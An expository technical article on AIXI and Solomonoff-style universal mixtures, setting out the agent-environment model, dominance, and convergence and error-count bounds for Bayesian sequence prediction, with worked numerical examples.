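# Convergence and optimality guarantees for agents that use a Solomonoff-style mixture over computable environments

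## The agent, the environment and the mixture

AIXI, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000, is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act in a world it knows nothing about beforehand. The agent treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward under the weighted average of all these environments. Nobody can run AIXI, because this weighted average is not computable. It is useful as an idealisation because one can prove results about how many serious prediction errors the agent makes, and about whether its actions ever become as good as those of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. These are different questions, because an agent collects evidence only about the actions it takes.

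AIXI combines two older theories. The first is Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964. According to Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), it joined Bayesian reasoning with his new theory of algorithmic probability. Solomonoff added the main convergence proof in 1978. The second is sequential decision theory, which determines how to maximize expected reward when the probabilities are known. Hutter wrote a book on the combination in 2005. The definition has changed little since, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

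### The interaction loop

At each time step t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment then returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and network packets, whose observations are camera and sensor data, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

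A policy π is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment ν is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible percept. The true environment is written μ. Either rule is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single outcome, and otherwise stochastic. During learning, one unexpected percept permanently rules out a deterministic environment but only makes a stochastic one less credible. An environment and a policy together determine the probability of every history, and μ^π denotes the distribution when policy π acts in the true environment.

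The next percept may depend on the whole history of percepts and actions. A door that locked at step 3 may stay locked forever, with nothing in the current observation to reveal it, and the agent may never meet the same situation twice. Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error) instead assumes a Markov decision process, where the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action. The only restriction here is that a percept cannot depend on future actions. Environments with this property are called "chronological". For such an environment ν, the notation ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) means the probability that ν produces those percepts when the agent takes those actions. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which ν assigns no probabilities.

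The agent is also separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike considers this separation accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for real agents, whose computing hardware is part of the world they act on.

### Value, discounting and the horizon

An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so the agent discounts: it multiplies the reward at step t by a number γ_t ≥ 0, where all these numbers have a finite sum. Write Γ_t for the discount weight that remains from step t on, γ_t + γ_{t+1} + and so forth. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is then

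V_ν^π(h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h ],

with the expectation taken under ν and π. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1 at every step, so that a shortfall of 0.1 means the same at step ten million as at step ten. The optimal value in ν is the highest value that any policy reaches there.

With finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a summable discount, there is always an optimal deterministic policy. Without discounting, an optimal policy may not exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a button that gives a reward of 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t, and no reward after that. No policy is optimal here, because pressing one step later always gives a larger reward, but an agent that never presses gets none.

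The usual choice is geometric discounting, γ_t = γ^t for a fixed γ below 1, which gives the next reward a share 1 − γ of the total weight. The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps k after which at most a fraction ε of the discount weight remains. Under geometric discounting this means γ^k ≤ ε, so k is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, ln 0.01 / ln 0.95 is about 89.8, so the horizon is 90 steps. For ε = 0.05 it is 59. An agent that plans only as far as the effective horizon misjudges the value of a policy by at most ε.

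This 90-step horizon is the same at every age of the agent, but under other discounts the horizon can grow. With γ_t = 1/t², the remaining weight is roughly 1/t and the horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 99t, so an agent at step 1,000 looks about 99,000 steps ahead. Several of the later theorems depend on whether the horizon stays bounded or grows. Another variant replaces the discount with a fixed lifespan of m steps and concerns the average reward per step as m increases. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* covers both this variant and the discounted one.

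### Complexity, prior and mixture

An environment is computable if there is a program that takes a history, an action and a required precision, prints the probability of each percept to that precision, and stops. This covers any game with computable rules against an opponent that is a program, and any process with finitely many hidden states and computable probabilities.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on a fixed universal machine, one that can run any other machine's programs. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which guarantees that the numbers 2^−K(ν) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior weights w_ν = 2^−K(ν). An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the idea to two old maxims, both of which a weighted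 sum follows: Epicurus advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the observations, and Ockham advised preferring the simplest.

The complexities depend on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. The values for two machines differ by at most the length of a program that translates between the machines, but that length can be large. Leike points out that AIXI is therefore not a unique agent, and that some machines are bad choices for it.

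The mixture ξ is the weighted sum

ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t).

The same formula applies to any countable class of environments with positive weights, and many results require only this. For the universal class, we can also picture ξ as the probability that the universal machine prints those percepts when it is given the agent's actions and runs a program whose bits are random coin flips.

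The agent learns by updating the mixture's weights with Bayes' rule. After history h, the weight of ν is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the percepts that occurred, divided by the probability that ξ assigned to them. The mixture's prediction for the next percept is the average of the environments' predictions under these updated weights.

For example, suppose the class contains only two environments, each with two levers, and lever A pays 0.4 on every pull in both. Lever B never pays in ν_1, which has complexity 10 bits. In ν_2, which has complexity 13 bits, B pays 1 with probability 1/2 on each pull and otherwise pays nothing. The prior odds are therefore 8 to 1 in favor of ν_1. If the agent pulls B and gets nothing, the odds rise to 16 to 1, because that outcome has probability 1 in ν_1 and 1/2 in ν_2. If B pays, ν_1 is ruled out. Pulling A leaves the odds at 8 to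 1, however many times the agent does it, because A pays the same in both environments.

### Semimeasures and dominance

Forming the mixture over the universal class requires listing the hypotheses, but no algorithm can tell which programs define a complete probability distribution. Some programs stop partway and print nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter note that one cannot filter these out, so the class has to include them.

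The members of the class are therefore semimeasures, which means that the probabilities they give to the possible next percepts may add up to less than the probability of the history so far. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, which uses sequences of zeros and ones, the empty string has probability 1 but each string of length n ≥ 1 has probability 2^−(n+1), so half the total probability is lost before the first symbol. Members of the class must also be lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate their probabilities from below with ever better estimates, but these estimates come with no bound on their error.

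*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) shows for sequences that admitting only proper, computable probability distributions simplifies matters less than one might hope, because no computable semimeasure can serve as a mixture over all of them. The larger class of lower semicomputable semimeasures does contain a mixture over its own members.

Researchers disagree about what the missing probability means. The value formula assigns it no reward, exactly as if the agent had entered a state where the reward is 0 forever, so an earlier paper by Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpreted it as the agent's estimate of its chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match any real chance of dying, and suggest interpreting it as ignorance about what comes next. Solomonoff rescaled the next-step probabilities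 so that they add up to 1, but the result is no longer lower semicomputable.

The property on which nearly everything later rests survives all this. It is dominance:

ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) ≥ w_μ · μ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t).

The inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as its μ term. It holds for every sequence of percepts and, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) spells out for environments, for every sequence of actions. Multiplying both sides by a policy's action probabilities gives the same inequality for whole histories, ξ^π ≥ w_μ μ^π.

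If μ has a complexity of 20 bits, then ξ gives every event at least about a millionth of its true probability, however long the sequence is. The log loss of ξ on the whole sequence, measured in bits, therefore exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ), which is 20 here. Both bounds require the mixture to include μ, an assumption called realizability.

### How AIXI chooses

If the agent knew μ, it would follow the policy with the highest value under μ. Not knowing it, AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under ξ. Written out for a planning limit of m steps, which one then lets grow without end, the action at step t is

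a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) · ξ(e_t…e_m | h ‖ a_t…a_m).

For each action available now, the agent considers every percept that might follow. After each percept, it assumes that it will again take the best action given what it would then have seen, and so on to step m. It weights the discounted reward of each such future by the probability that ξ assigns to the percepts in it, then takes the first action of the plan with the highest total. Maxima and sums alternate in time order because an action may depend on earlier percepts but not on later ones. The agent may break ties in any way.

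The rule has no separate instruction to explore, but it accounts for the value of information, so the pure mixture agent explores when its own beliefs make that worthwhile. In the two-lever case, with odds of 8 to 1, the agent gives ν_1 probability 8/9. At γ = 0.95 the next reward carries 5% of the value, so giving up lever A for a single pull loses 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 if ν_1 is true, or 0.018 after weighting by 8/9. If ν_2 is true, B is better than A by 0.1 on average, so the weighted gain cannot exceed 0.1/9, about 0.011. The agent therefore never pulls B, and it never finds out which environment it is in, even though it predicts every reward perfectly. At γ = 0.99 the weighted loss from one pull falls to 0.0036. The plan "try B once, keep it if it gives a reward, otherwise go back to A" has a weighted gain of 0.0056, so the agent tries B.

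### Kinds of convergence

The theorems in this field show that some gap goes to zero, such as the gap between the mixture's probability for the next percept and the true probability, or between the agent's value and the optimal value. The sense in which the gap converges differs between theorems. X_t denotes the gap at step t on a history that the true environment and the agent's policy produce together.

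Convergence with probability one means that the gap X_t goes to zero on all histories except a set of probability zero. On each history where X_t goes to zero, it exceeds any given ε > 0 at only finitely many steps, but convergence alone gives no bound on when the last of those steps occurs.

A stronger guarantee is that the expected squares of the gaps, summed over all time, come to a finite number c. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* calls this convergence in mean sum and notes that it implies convergence with probability one. Every step with a gap above ε adds more than ε² to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most c/ε². This bound does not determine when those steps occur. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* notes that a finite sum does not imply that the expected squared gap falls faster than 1/t, because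 the squares need not fall steadily.

Some results establish only convergence in mean, meaning the expected gap at step t goes to zero. An agent that blunders at step t with probability 1/t, independently at each step, meets this condition but still blunders infinitely often with probability 1.

Convergence on average over time means that (X_1 + … + X_t)/t goes to zero, which can happen even if failures never stop. For example, if the gap X_t is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and every later power of two, and 0 otherwise, failures become increasingly rare but continue forever. There are 20 in the first million steps, and the average gap over those steps is 0.00002.

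## The bound on the number of large prediction errors

In the simplest case, there are no actions and the predictor cannot affect what it sees. It watches a sequence of symbols, such as a daily record of sun and rain, and before each symbol it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The true rule μ is a computable probability distribution over such sequences. The mixture ξ is the same weighted sum as before, over a class that contains μ, but without conditioning on actions.

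In 1978 Solomonoff gave a short proof for this case that the expected sum of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones is finite, however long the sequence runs, with a bound set by K(μ). In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter regards this as the main reason to trust Solomonoff's method on long sequences of low complexity.

### From dominance to squared errors

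Rearranging the dominance inequality and taking logarithms gives

ln [ μ(x_1…x_n) / ξ(x_1…x_n) ] ≤ ln(1/w_μ).

This holds for every string, so it also holds on average when μ generates the string. The average of the left side is the relative entropy between μ and ξ over the first n symbols, written D_n. With w_μ = 2^−K(μ), the right side is K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 for each bit of complexity. If μ has a complexity of 100 bits, D_n is at most about 69.3 for every n.

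The next step splits this total into one term per symbol. By the chain rule, the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so D_n is the sum of the expected values of d_1, d_2, … d_n, where

d_t = Σ_x μ(x | past) · ln [ μ(x | past) / ξ(x | past) ].

The log ratio for the symbol that occurs can be negative, because ξ sometimes gives that symbol more probability than μ does. But its average, d_t, is never negative, so a good prediction at one step cannot cancel a bad one at another.

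It remains to turn relative entropy into an ordinary prediction error. With two possible symbols, let y be the true probability of a 1 and z the mixture's. A standard inequality gives

2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

The right side is d_t. The left side is the sum of the squared errors on the two symbols, since the two probabilities are off by the same amount in opposite directions.

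Solomonoff's theorem covered only binary sequences. In 2001 Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, extended it to any finite alphabet by reducing the general case to this one. He sorts the symbols into two groups, those that ξ underestimates and those that it overestimates, and treats each group as a single symbol. Merging symbols in this way can only lower the relative entropy. Within a group all the errors have the same sign, so the sum of their squares is at most the square of their sum. The two-symbol inequality then covers the whole alphabet, and adding up over time gives

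E[ Σ_t Σ_x (μ(x | past) − ξ(x | past))² ] ≤ ln(1/w_μ) = K(μ) ln 2.

This bound does not include the size of the alphabet, and *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves a version for countably many symbols. The bound also holds when ξ is only a semimeasure. Some constructions of the universal mixture add to K(μ) a constant that depends on the universal machine.

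For example, let the class have two members of equal weight, where μ is a fair coin that produces zeros and ones and ν produces only ones. The bound on total relative entropy is then ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Before the first symbol, ξ gives a 1 probability 0.75, so d_1 is about 0.144 and the squared error is 0.125. If the first symbol is 0, the weight of ν drops to zero and ξ predicts perfectly from then on. If it is 1, the weight of ν rises to 2/3 and ξ's next prediction is worse, because it gives another 1 probability 5/6. Over all histories, the expected relative entropies add up to exactly ln 2, so the first inequality is tight here. The expected squared errors add up to about 0.42.

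### Counting the deviations

Define an ε-deviation as a step at which the Euclidean distance between the two predictions (the square root of the summed squared errors) exceeds ε. The squared errors have an expected sum of at most ln(1/w_μ), so by the c/ε² rule for convergence in mean sum, the expected number of ε-deviations over all time is at most

ln(1/w_μ) / ε².

For K(μ) = 100 bits and ε = 0.1, the bound is 69.3/0.01, or about 6,930 steps. Halving ε to 0.05 raises it to about 27,700.

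These figures are averages over the sequences that μ might produce. Markov's inequality gives a bound that holds for most individual sequences, because a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of ε-deviations is at most ln(1/w_μ)/(ε²δ). In the example, this bound is about 138,600 for δ = 0.05.

The constant depends on the measure of distance between two predictions. Solomonoff's original version concerns the probability of a single symbol in a binary sequence and has an extra factor of 1/2. Several later results use the Hellinger distance, which takes the square root of each probability before computing the Euclidean distance.

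| A deviation is a step at which | Bound on the expected number | K(μ) = 100 bits, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| the probability of a 1, in a binary sequence, is off by more than ε | ln(1/w_μ) / (2ε²) | 3,466 |
| the Euclidean distance exceeds ε | ln(1/w_μ) / ε² | 6,931 |
| the Hellinger distance exceeds ε | ln(1/w_μ) / ε² | 6,931 |
| the absolute errors, added over all symbols, exceed ε | 2 ln(1/w_μ) / ε² | 13,863 |

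All four distances measure absolute gaps, so they can be small even when the relative gap is large. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter proves that the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true one goes to 1 for the symbols that actually occur, but this can fail for symbols that do not occur. In his example, μ gives a 1 at step t with probability 1/(2t³), and the only other hypothesis gives it with probability 1/(2t²). A sequence of all zeros is quite likely under both and does little to separate them. With equal prior weights, after 1,000 zeros the mixture's probability for a 1 is more than 400 times too high, and the factor keeps growing in proportion to t. Both probabilities are below one in a million by then, so the difference adds very little to the squared errors, and a predictor can easily meet the bound while being badly wrong about the odds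 of a rare event.

### How much worse than average a sequence can be

Markov's inequality gives a loose bound here. Lattimore and colleagues cite an earlier result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distances add up to at most ln(1/w_μ) + 2 ln(1/δ), a bound they call essentially unimprovable. In the running example with δ = 0.05, that total is 75.3, so there are at most about 7,530 Hellinger deviations above 0.1, compared with 138,600 from Markov's inequality. A squared Euclidean distance is at most twice the squared Hellinger distance, so there are at most about 15,060 Euclidean deviations above 0.1. The improvement over Markov's inequality grows as δ shrinks. For a failure probability of one in a million, the Hellinger bound rises only to about 9,700, while Markov's inequality gives almost 7 billion.

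For relative entropy itself, Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total over all time is at most

e · ln(6/δ) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w_μ)).

At δ = 0.001, the bound is about 1,820 in the running example, compared with 69,300 from Markov's inequality. It grows with the square of ln(1/δ), and the fair coin example shows why this is unavoidable.

With probability 1/1,024 the coin starts with ten ones. By then ν has almost all the weight, and the relative entropies of the first eleven predictions add up to 16.4, compared with an average of 0.69 over all sequences. If the first twenty tosses are all ones, which happens about once in a million sequences, the total reaches 66.6. Doubling the run roughly quadruples the total, because each further 1 raises the next d_t by about 0.35. The squared Hellinger distance stays below 0.6 at every step in this example, so its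 total grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

### Sequences without randomness

The bound is much stronger when μ is deterministic and always produces the same sequence. Dominance then applies to that one sequence, so the log losses of ξ on its successive symbols add up to at most K(μ) ln 2. Each log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that ξ gives to the actual next symbol. Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, conclude that the shortfalls 1 − p also add up to at most K(μ) ln 2, without any squaring. If K(μ) is 100 bits, ξ gives the actual symbol a probability below 0.9 at most 693 times. The general binary bound allows 3,466 errors of this size and limits only their expected number, whereas this bound is certain because it involves no averaging over sequences.

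Suppose the predictor must also guess each symbol, and always guesses the one with the highest probability under ξ. If the guess is wrong, ξ gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, because the guessed symbol was at least as probable. Each wrong guess therefore adds at least one bit of log loss, and the total log loss is at most K(μ) bits. For example, the predictor makes at most 100 wrong guesses on a deterministic sequence of complexity 100, even if the sequence is infinite.

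No method improves on this bound in the worst case. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* considers a class of 2^n binary sequences, one for each possible beginning of length n. Any deterministic predictor gets all of the first n symbols wrong on one of these sequences. With equal weights, log₂(1/w_μ) is n, so the upper bound of n errors is tight for this class.

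In other classes the bound can be far too loose. Chernov and colleagues describe a sequence that repeats one random image forever, where each symbol is a full image of 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits of color per pixel. The complexity of the sequence is about 6.3 million bits, so the bound permits millions of errors. Any reasonable method would predict the same image again after seeing it a few times. The universal mixture does too, and its total error is bounded by a constant, because the first image supplies nearly all the information in μ.

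### Wrong guesses when the sequence is random

When μ is stochastic, even a predictor that knows μ can guess wrong, so the useful measure is the number of additional errors that come from not knowing μ. Let E_μ be the expected number of errors in the first n guesses of a predictor that always guesses the most probable symbol under μ, and let E_ξ be the corresponding number for a predictor that uses ξ instead.

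Solomonoff's theorem does not by itself guarantee that the mixture predictor makes finitely many errors whenever the informed predictor does. Hutter points out that the informed predictor's chance of error could fall as 1/n² while the mixture predictor's falls only as 1/n. The squared differences between these chances have a finite sum, as the theorem requires, but the informed predictor would make finitely many errors in expectation and the mixture predictor infinitely many. Convergence of the probabilities also does not make the guesses converge, because the predictors can disagree when the outcomes are almost equally likely. If the true probability of rain is 0.501 and the mixture's is 0.499, the two predictors make opposite guesses.

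Hutter proved in 2001 that neither problem does much harm, for any finite alphabet:

0 ≤ E_ξ − E_μ ≤ D_n + √(4 E_μ D_n + D_n²) ≤ 2D_n + 2√(E_μ D_n).

A small error in the mixture's probabilities can add only a little to the chance of a wrong prediction. Suppose the informed predictor names symbol m and the mixture predictor names s, and let c be the difference between their true probabilities, which is the additional chance of error from guessing s. Since the mixture ξ ranks s at least as high as m, its probabilities for the two symbols must have a total squared error of at least c²/2. A disagreement that adds 0.2 to the chance of error therefore uses up at least 0.02 of the total squared error that Solomonoff's theorem allows, and one that adds 0.002 uses up at least 0.000002.

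The total expected number of extra errors, E_ξ − E_μ, is at most √(2 Q S), where Q is the expected number of times the two predictors predict different symbols and S is the expected sum of squared errors. Whenever their predictions differ, at least one is wrong, so Q is at most E_ξ + E_μ. Since S is at most D_n, substituting both bounds and solving for E_ξ gives the theorem.

If K(μ) = 100 bits and the informed predictor gets 300,000 of a million guesses wrong, the mixture predictor makes at most about 9,190 more errors, or 3% more. After a hundred million guesses at the same error rate, the excess is at most about 91,300, or 0.3% of the informed predictor's 30 million errors. The number of additional errors may keep growing, but the ratio of the two predictors' error totals goes to 1.

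The square-root term comes from sequences whose true probabilities stay close to a tie. If the true probability of a 1 in a binary sequence is always more than ε away from 1/2, the mixture predictor chooses the less likely symbol only when its own probability is off by more than ε. Its expected excess over all time is then at most ln(1/w_μ)/ε², which is finite. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* also constructs near-tie cases where the general bound holds with equality. The construction uses a class containing every sequence of coin flips in which the probability of a 1 at each step is either (1 + ε)/2 or (1 − ε)/2. On such a class, every deterministic predictor, Bayesian or not, has an excess of at least half the bound in some environment. Hutter left open whether this factor-of-two gap can be closed.

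Hutter illustrates the error bound with a betting game. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with the colors reversed, and switches between them by a fixed rule that the player does not know. Each bet costs $3 and a correct guess returns $5, so a player makes money if fewer than 2/5 of the guesses are wrong. Someone who knows the rule guesses wrong 1/3 of the time and earns about 33 cents a round. The bound guarantees the mixture predictor a positive expected profit after roughly 229 rounds per bit of complexity in the dealer's rule, plus a constant. For a rule of 100 bits this is about 22,900 rounds, although the expected profit may become positive earlier.

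The same game shows why the predictor should name the most probable color rather than guess at random in proportion to the probabilities. A player who knows the rule but guesses black two thirds of the time when black has probability 2/3 is wrong in 4/9 of the rounds and loses about 22 cents a round. A player who guesses this way using ξ has the same long-run result, so the method is unprofitable even if the probabilities converge perfectly.

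### Other losses

In most decisions, some errors are worse than others. In an example from *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, carrying an umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while wearing sunglasses gives a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of rain is above 1/8. Given any such table of losses between 0 and 1, a predictor can choose the action with the lowest expected loss under its own probabilities.

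Hutter proves that the bound keeps its form. If L_μ and L_ξ are the expected total losses of the informed predictor and the mixture predictor over n steps, then

0 ≤ L_ξ − L_μ ≤ D_n + √(4 L_μ D_n + D_n²).

The mixture predictor's total loss is therefore finite whenever the informed predictor's is. If the informed predictor's loss grows without bound, the ratio of the two losses goes to 1. No other predictor can do much better than the mixture, since its expected loss is at least L_ξ − 2√(L_ξ D_n). For some loss functions, including logarithmic and squared loss, the square-root term disappears and the total excess is at most ln(1/w_μ).

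An earlier bound by Merhav and Feder limits the excess to √(2n D_n), which grows with the number of steps even if the informed predictor loses almost nothing. If D_n is 69.3 and the informed predictor loses 10,000 over a million steps, their bound is about 11,800 and Hutter's is about 1,740. When the informed predictor's average loss is above 1/2, the older bound can be tighter, but by at most a factor of √2 and an additive constant.

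All of these results require that the predictor's actions not affect the sequence. For example, carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, so the best action at each step is the one with the lowest expected loss at that step, and the predictor sees tomorrow's weather whatever it does today.

### No final date and no running count

The bound does not give a step after which large errors stop, because it counts an error at step ten billion the same as one at step ten. For repeated independent draws from one distribution, the typical error after n observations is of order 1/√n, but Chernov and colleagues note that the universal class is too broad for any useful estimate like this at a particular step.

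The bound on the errors still to come depends on the current weight of μ, so a predictor can calculate it only if it knows which member of the class is μ, and in that case it would not need the mixture. The bound holds because the mixture after a history x is again a mixture, with the updated weights in place of the prior ones. Lattimore and colleagues use this fact in their proofs. It implies that the expected relative entropy still to come is at most the logarithm of one over the current weight of μ. If that weight has risen from 2^−100 to 1/2, the expected total still to come is at most 0.69, which allows about 69 more deviations at ε = 0.1.

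Chernov and colleagues instead bound future errors in terms of complexity. After a history x of length l, the expected total of these errors is at most (K(μ | x) + K(l)) ln 2, up to a constant, where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ given x as input. This explains the repeated image, since K(μ | x) is close to zero once x contains the picture. The bound does not provide a running count, because it again depends on the unknown μ and no program computes K. Finding a program for μ shows that K(μ) is at most that program's length, but a shorter one may exist.

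No finite amount of data can rule out further errors in the universal class. Given any binary history and any number m, we can extend the history with the opposite of the mixture predictor's guess m times, then add zeros forever. The resulting sequence is computable, since a program can store its finite beginning and print zeros afterwards, and the predictor makes at least m more errors on it. This is consistent with the error bound, because a sequence that causes that many errors must have a complexity of about m bits or more. After a million correct predictions, there may be good reason to expect few further errors, but there is no proof that there will be fewer than m.

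For small classes, Lattimore and colleagues provide a partial remedy, an upper limit on the current error that requires no knowledge of μ beyond its prior weight. The limit uses the expected information gain c_t, which measures how much the next symbol should shift the weights on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true d_t is at most c_t/(w_μ δ) at every step simultaneously. In a finite class with equal weights, w_μ is known in advance, and the limit goes to zero with probability one. The predictor can then flag whether its next prediction is reliable.

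The drawback is the factor 1/(w_μ δ), which can be very large. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, it is 20,000, so c_t must fall below 0.0000005 before the predictor can certify that d_t is below 0.01. For a μ with a complexity of 100 bits in the universal class, the factor is about 2.5 × 10^31, and the predictor would need K(μ) to calculate it.

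## Which errors the bound counts, and when they can fall

A large error can come arbitrarily late, for example in a sequence of n zeros followed by ones forever. The beginnings "n zeros, then a 1" exclude each other for different n, so the probabilities that ξ gives them add up to at most 1. Chernov and colleagues use this to show that after n zeros, ξ gives the first 1 a probability of at most 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. For a typical n near a million, K(n) is at least about 20 bits, so ξ gives that 1 a probability of roughly one in a million. The whole sequence also has a complexity of about K(n). This one error, after a million almost perfect predictions, therefore accounts for nearly all the error the bound allows, and a larger n delays it further.

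### Errors after a given past

After a history x of length l, the bound from the previous section limits the expected total of future errors to (K(μ | x) + K(l)) ln 2, up to a constant. In this example, K(μ | x) is close to zero after n zeros, because a program that receives those zeros as input can count them and then switch to ones. The bound therefore needs the length term K(l) to cover the large error at the next step. Ordinary conditional complexity lets a program use the point where its input ends, but the predictor receives the history one symbol at a time, with no signal that length n differs from any other length.

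Chernov and colleagues prove a second bound that avoids the length term. They define a conditional complexity K*(μ | x) in which the program reads the history symbol by symbol and must work out for itself when it has read enough. The expected total of future errors is then at most

(K*(μ | x) + K(d)) ln 2,

up to a constant, where d is log₂(ξ(x)/μ(x)), rounded up. This number is the randomness deficiency of x, and it measures how untypical x is of μ. For example, suppose a sequence repeats a block of n zeros and a single 1. After the first block, a program can find n by counting zeros until it reaches the 1, so K* is close to zero. The length-based bound allows about K(n) bits of further error, while the new one allows K(K(n)), which is roughly the logarithm of that.

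On a random sequence the second bound does not grow with the length of the history, but on an untypical history the errors still to come can grow without limit. Suppose μ is a fair coin and the first l tosses all came up zero. As l increases, the mixture's probability for another zero approaches 1. It gives a 1 a probability of only about 2^−K(l), when the true probability is 1/2. The relative entropy of that single prediction is about half of K(l) ln 2. Chernov and colleagues show that something similar can happen for every computable μ that gives each binary string a positive probability, but only on a set of sequences with probability zero.

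### Convergence on individual random sequences

Convergence with probability one allows exceptions but doesn't specify which sequences they are. An endless run of zeros from a fair coin is an obvious exception, and one might hope that all the others are just as clearly non-random. The standard way to make this precise is Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if there is a constant c such that ξ assigns each initial segment of the sequence at most c times the probability that μ assigns it. These sequences pass every statistical test that a program can carry out, and together they have probability 1 under μ.

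Convergence on every random sequence would therefore be a stronger result than Solomonoff's. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, show that this convergence fails for at least some universal mixtures. For the fair coin, they construct a semimeasure r adapted to a specific random sequence, roughly the first one in alphabetical order. Averaging any universal mixture with r gives another universal mixture, because halving the weights preserves dominance. They prove that at least one of the two mixtures differs from the true probability of 1/2 by more than a fixed amount, on a fraction of steps that does not go to zero. They also point out that a standard textbook contained an incorrect proof that convergence always holds.

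They left open whether some other universal mixture converges on all random sequences. They constructed a mixture over a smaller class that does, but it does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Failure on a single random sequence does not contradict Solomonoff's theorem, because the theorem guarantees convergence only with probability one, and any single infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero. But a given universal mixture may fail to predict a sequence well even if the sequence passes every computable test of randomness.

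### Predicting only some of the symbols

All the results so far require the entire sequence to come from a computable distribution. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary and follow no computable rule. The even bits are easy to predict, but Solomonoff's theorem does not apply. Classification has the same structure when a learner sees each image, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label. A short program may be able to produce the labels even if no simple program describes which images arrive.

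Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, consider a program that at each step either predicts the next bit or abstains. If it makes infinitely many predictions and all are correct, the mixture's probability for the correct bit goes to 1 at those positions. This result requires Solomonoff's rescaling of the probabilities. Without rescaling, it can fail even for repeated bits, because the mixture can keep giving too much probability to the sequence stopping. Lattimore and colleagues found this surprising because rescaling had made no difference to other results in the field.

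Lattimore and colleagues' proof compares the probability of a wrong continuation with the probability of the history. Any program that prints the wrong bit at a predicted position can be cut off at that mistake, so the total probability of the wrong continuation is about 2 to the minus its Kolmogorov complexity. A separate theorem implies that this becomes negligible compared with the probability of the history. Lattimore and colleagues cited that theorem as a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public proof. The theorem also gave no rate of convergence.

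Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove such rates by a different method. If a k-bit program decides which strings follow a pattern, the sum of the squared probabilities given to the wrong bit, taken over the positions that the pattern determines, is at most a constant times k⁴ · 4^k. The sum of the unsquared probabilities can grow without bound. For some patterns, such as repeated bits or a zero in every even position, there are arbitrarily long strings of N bits that follow the pattern and on which this sum is at least a constant times log N / (log log N)². For a fixed pattern, it is at most of order (log N)² (log log N)².

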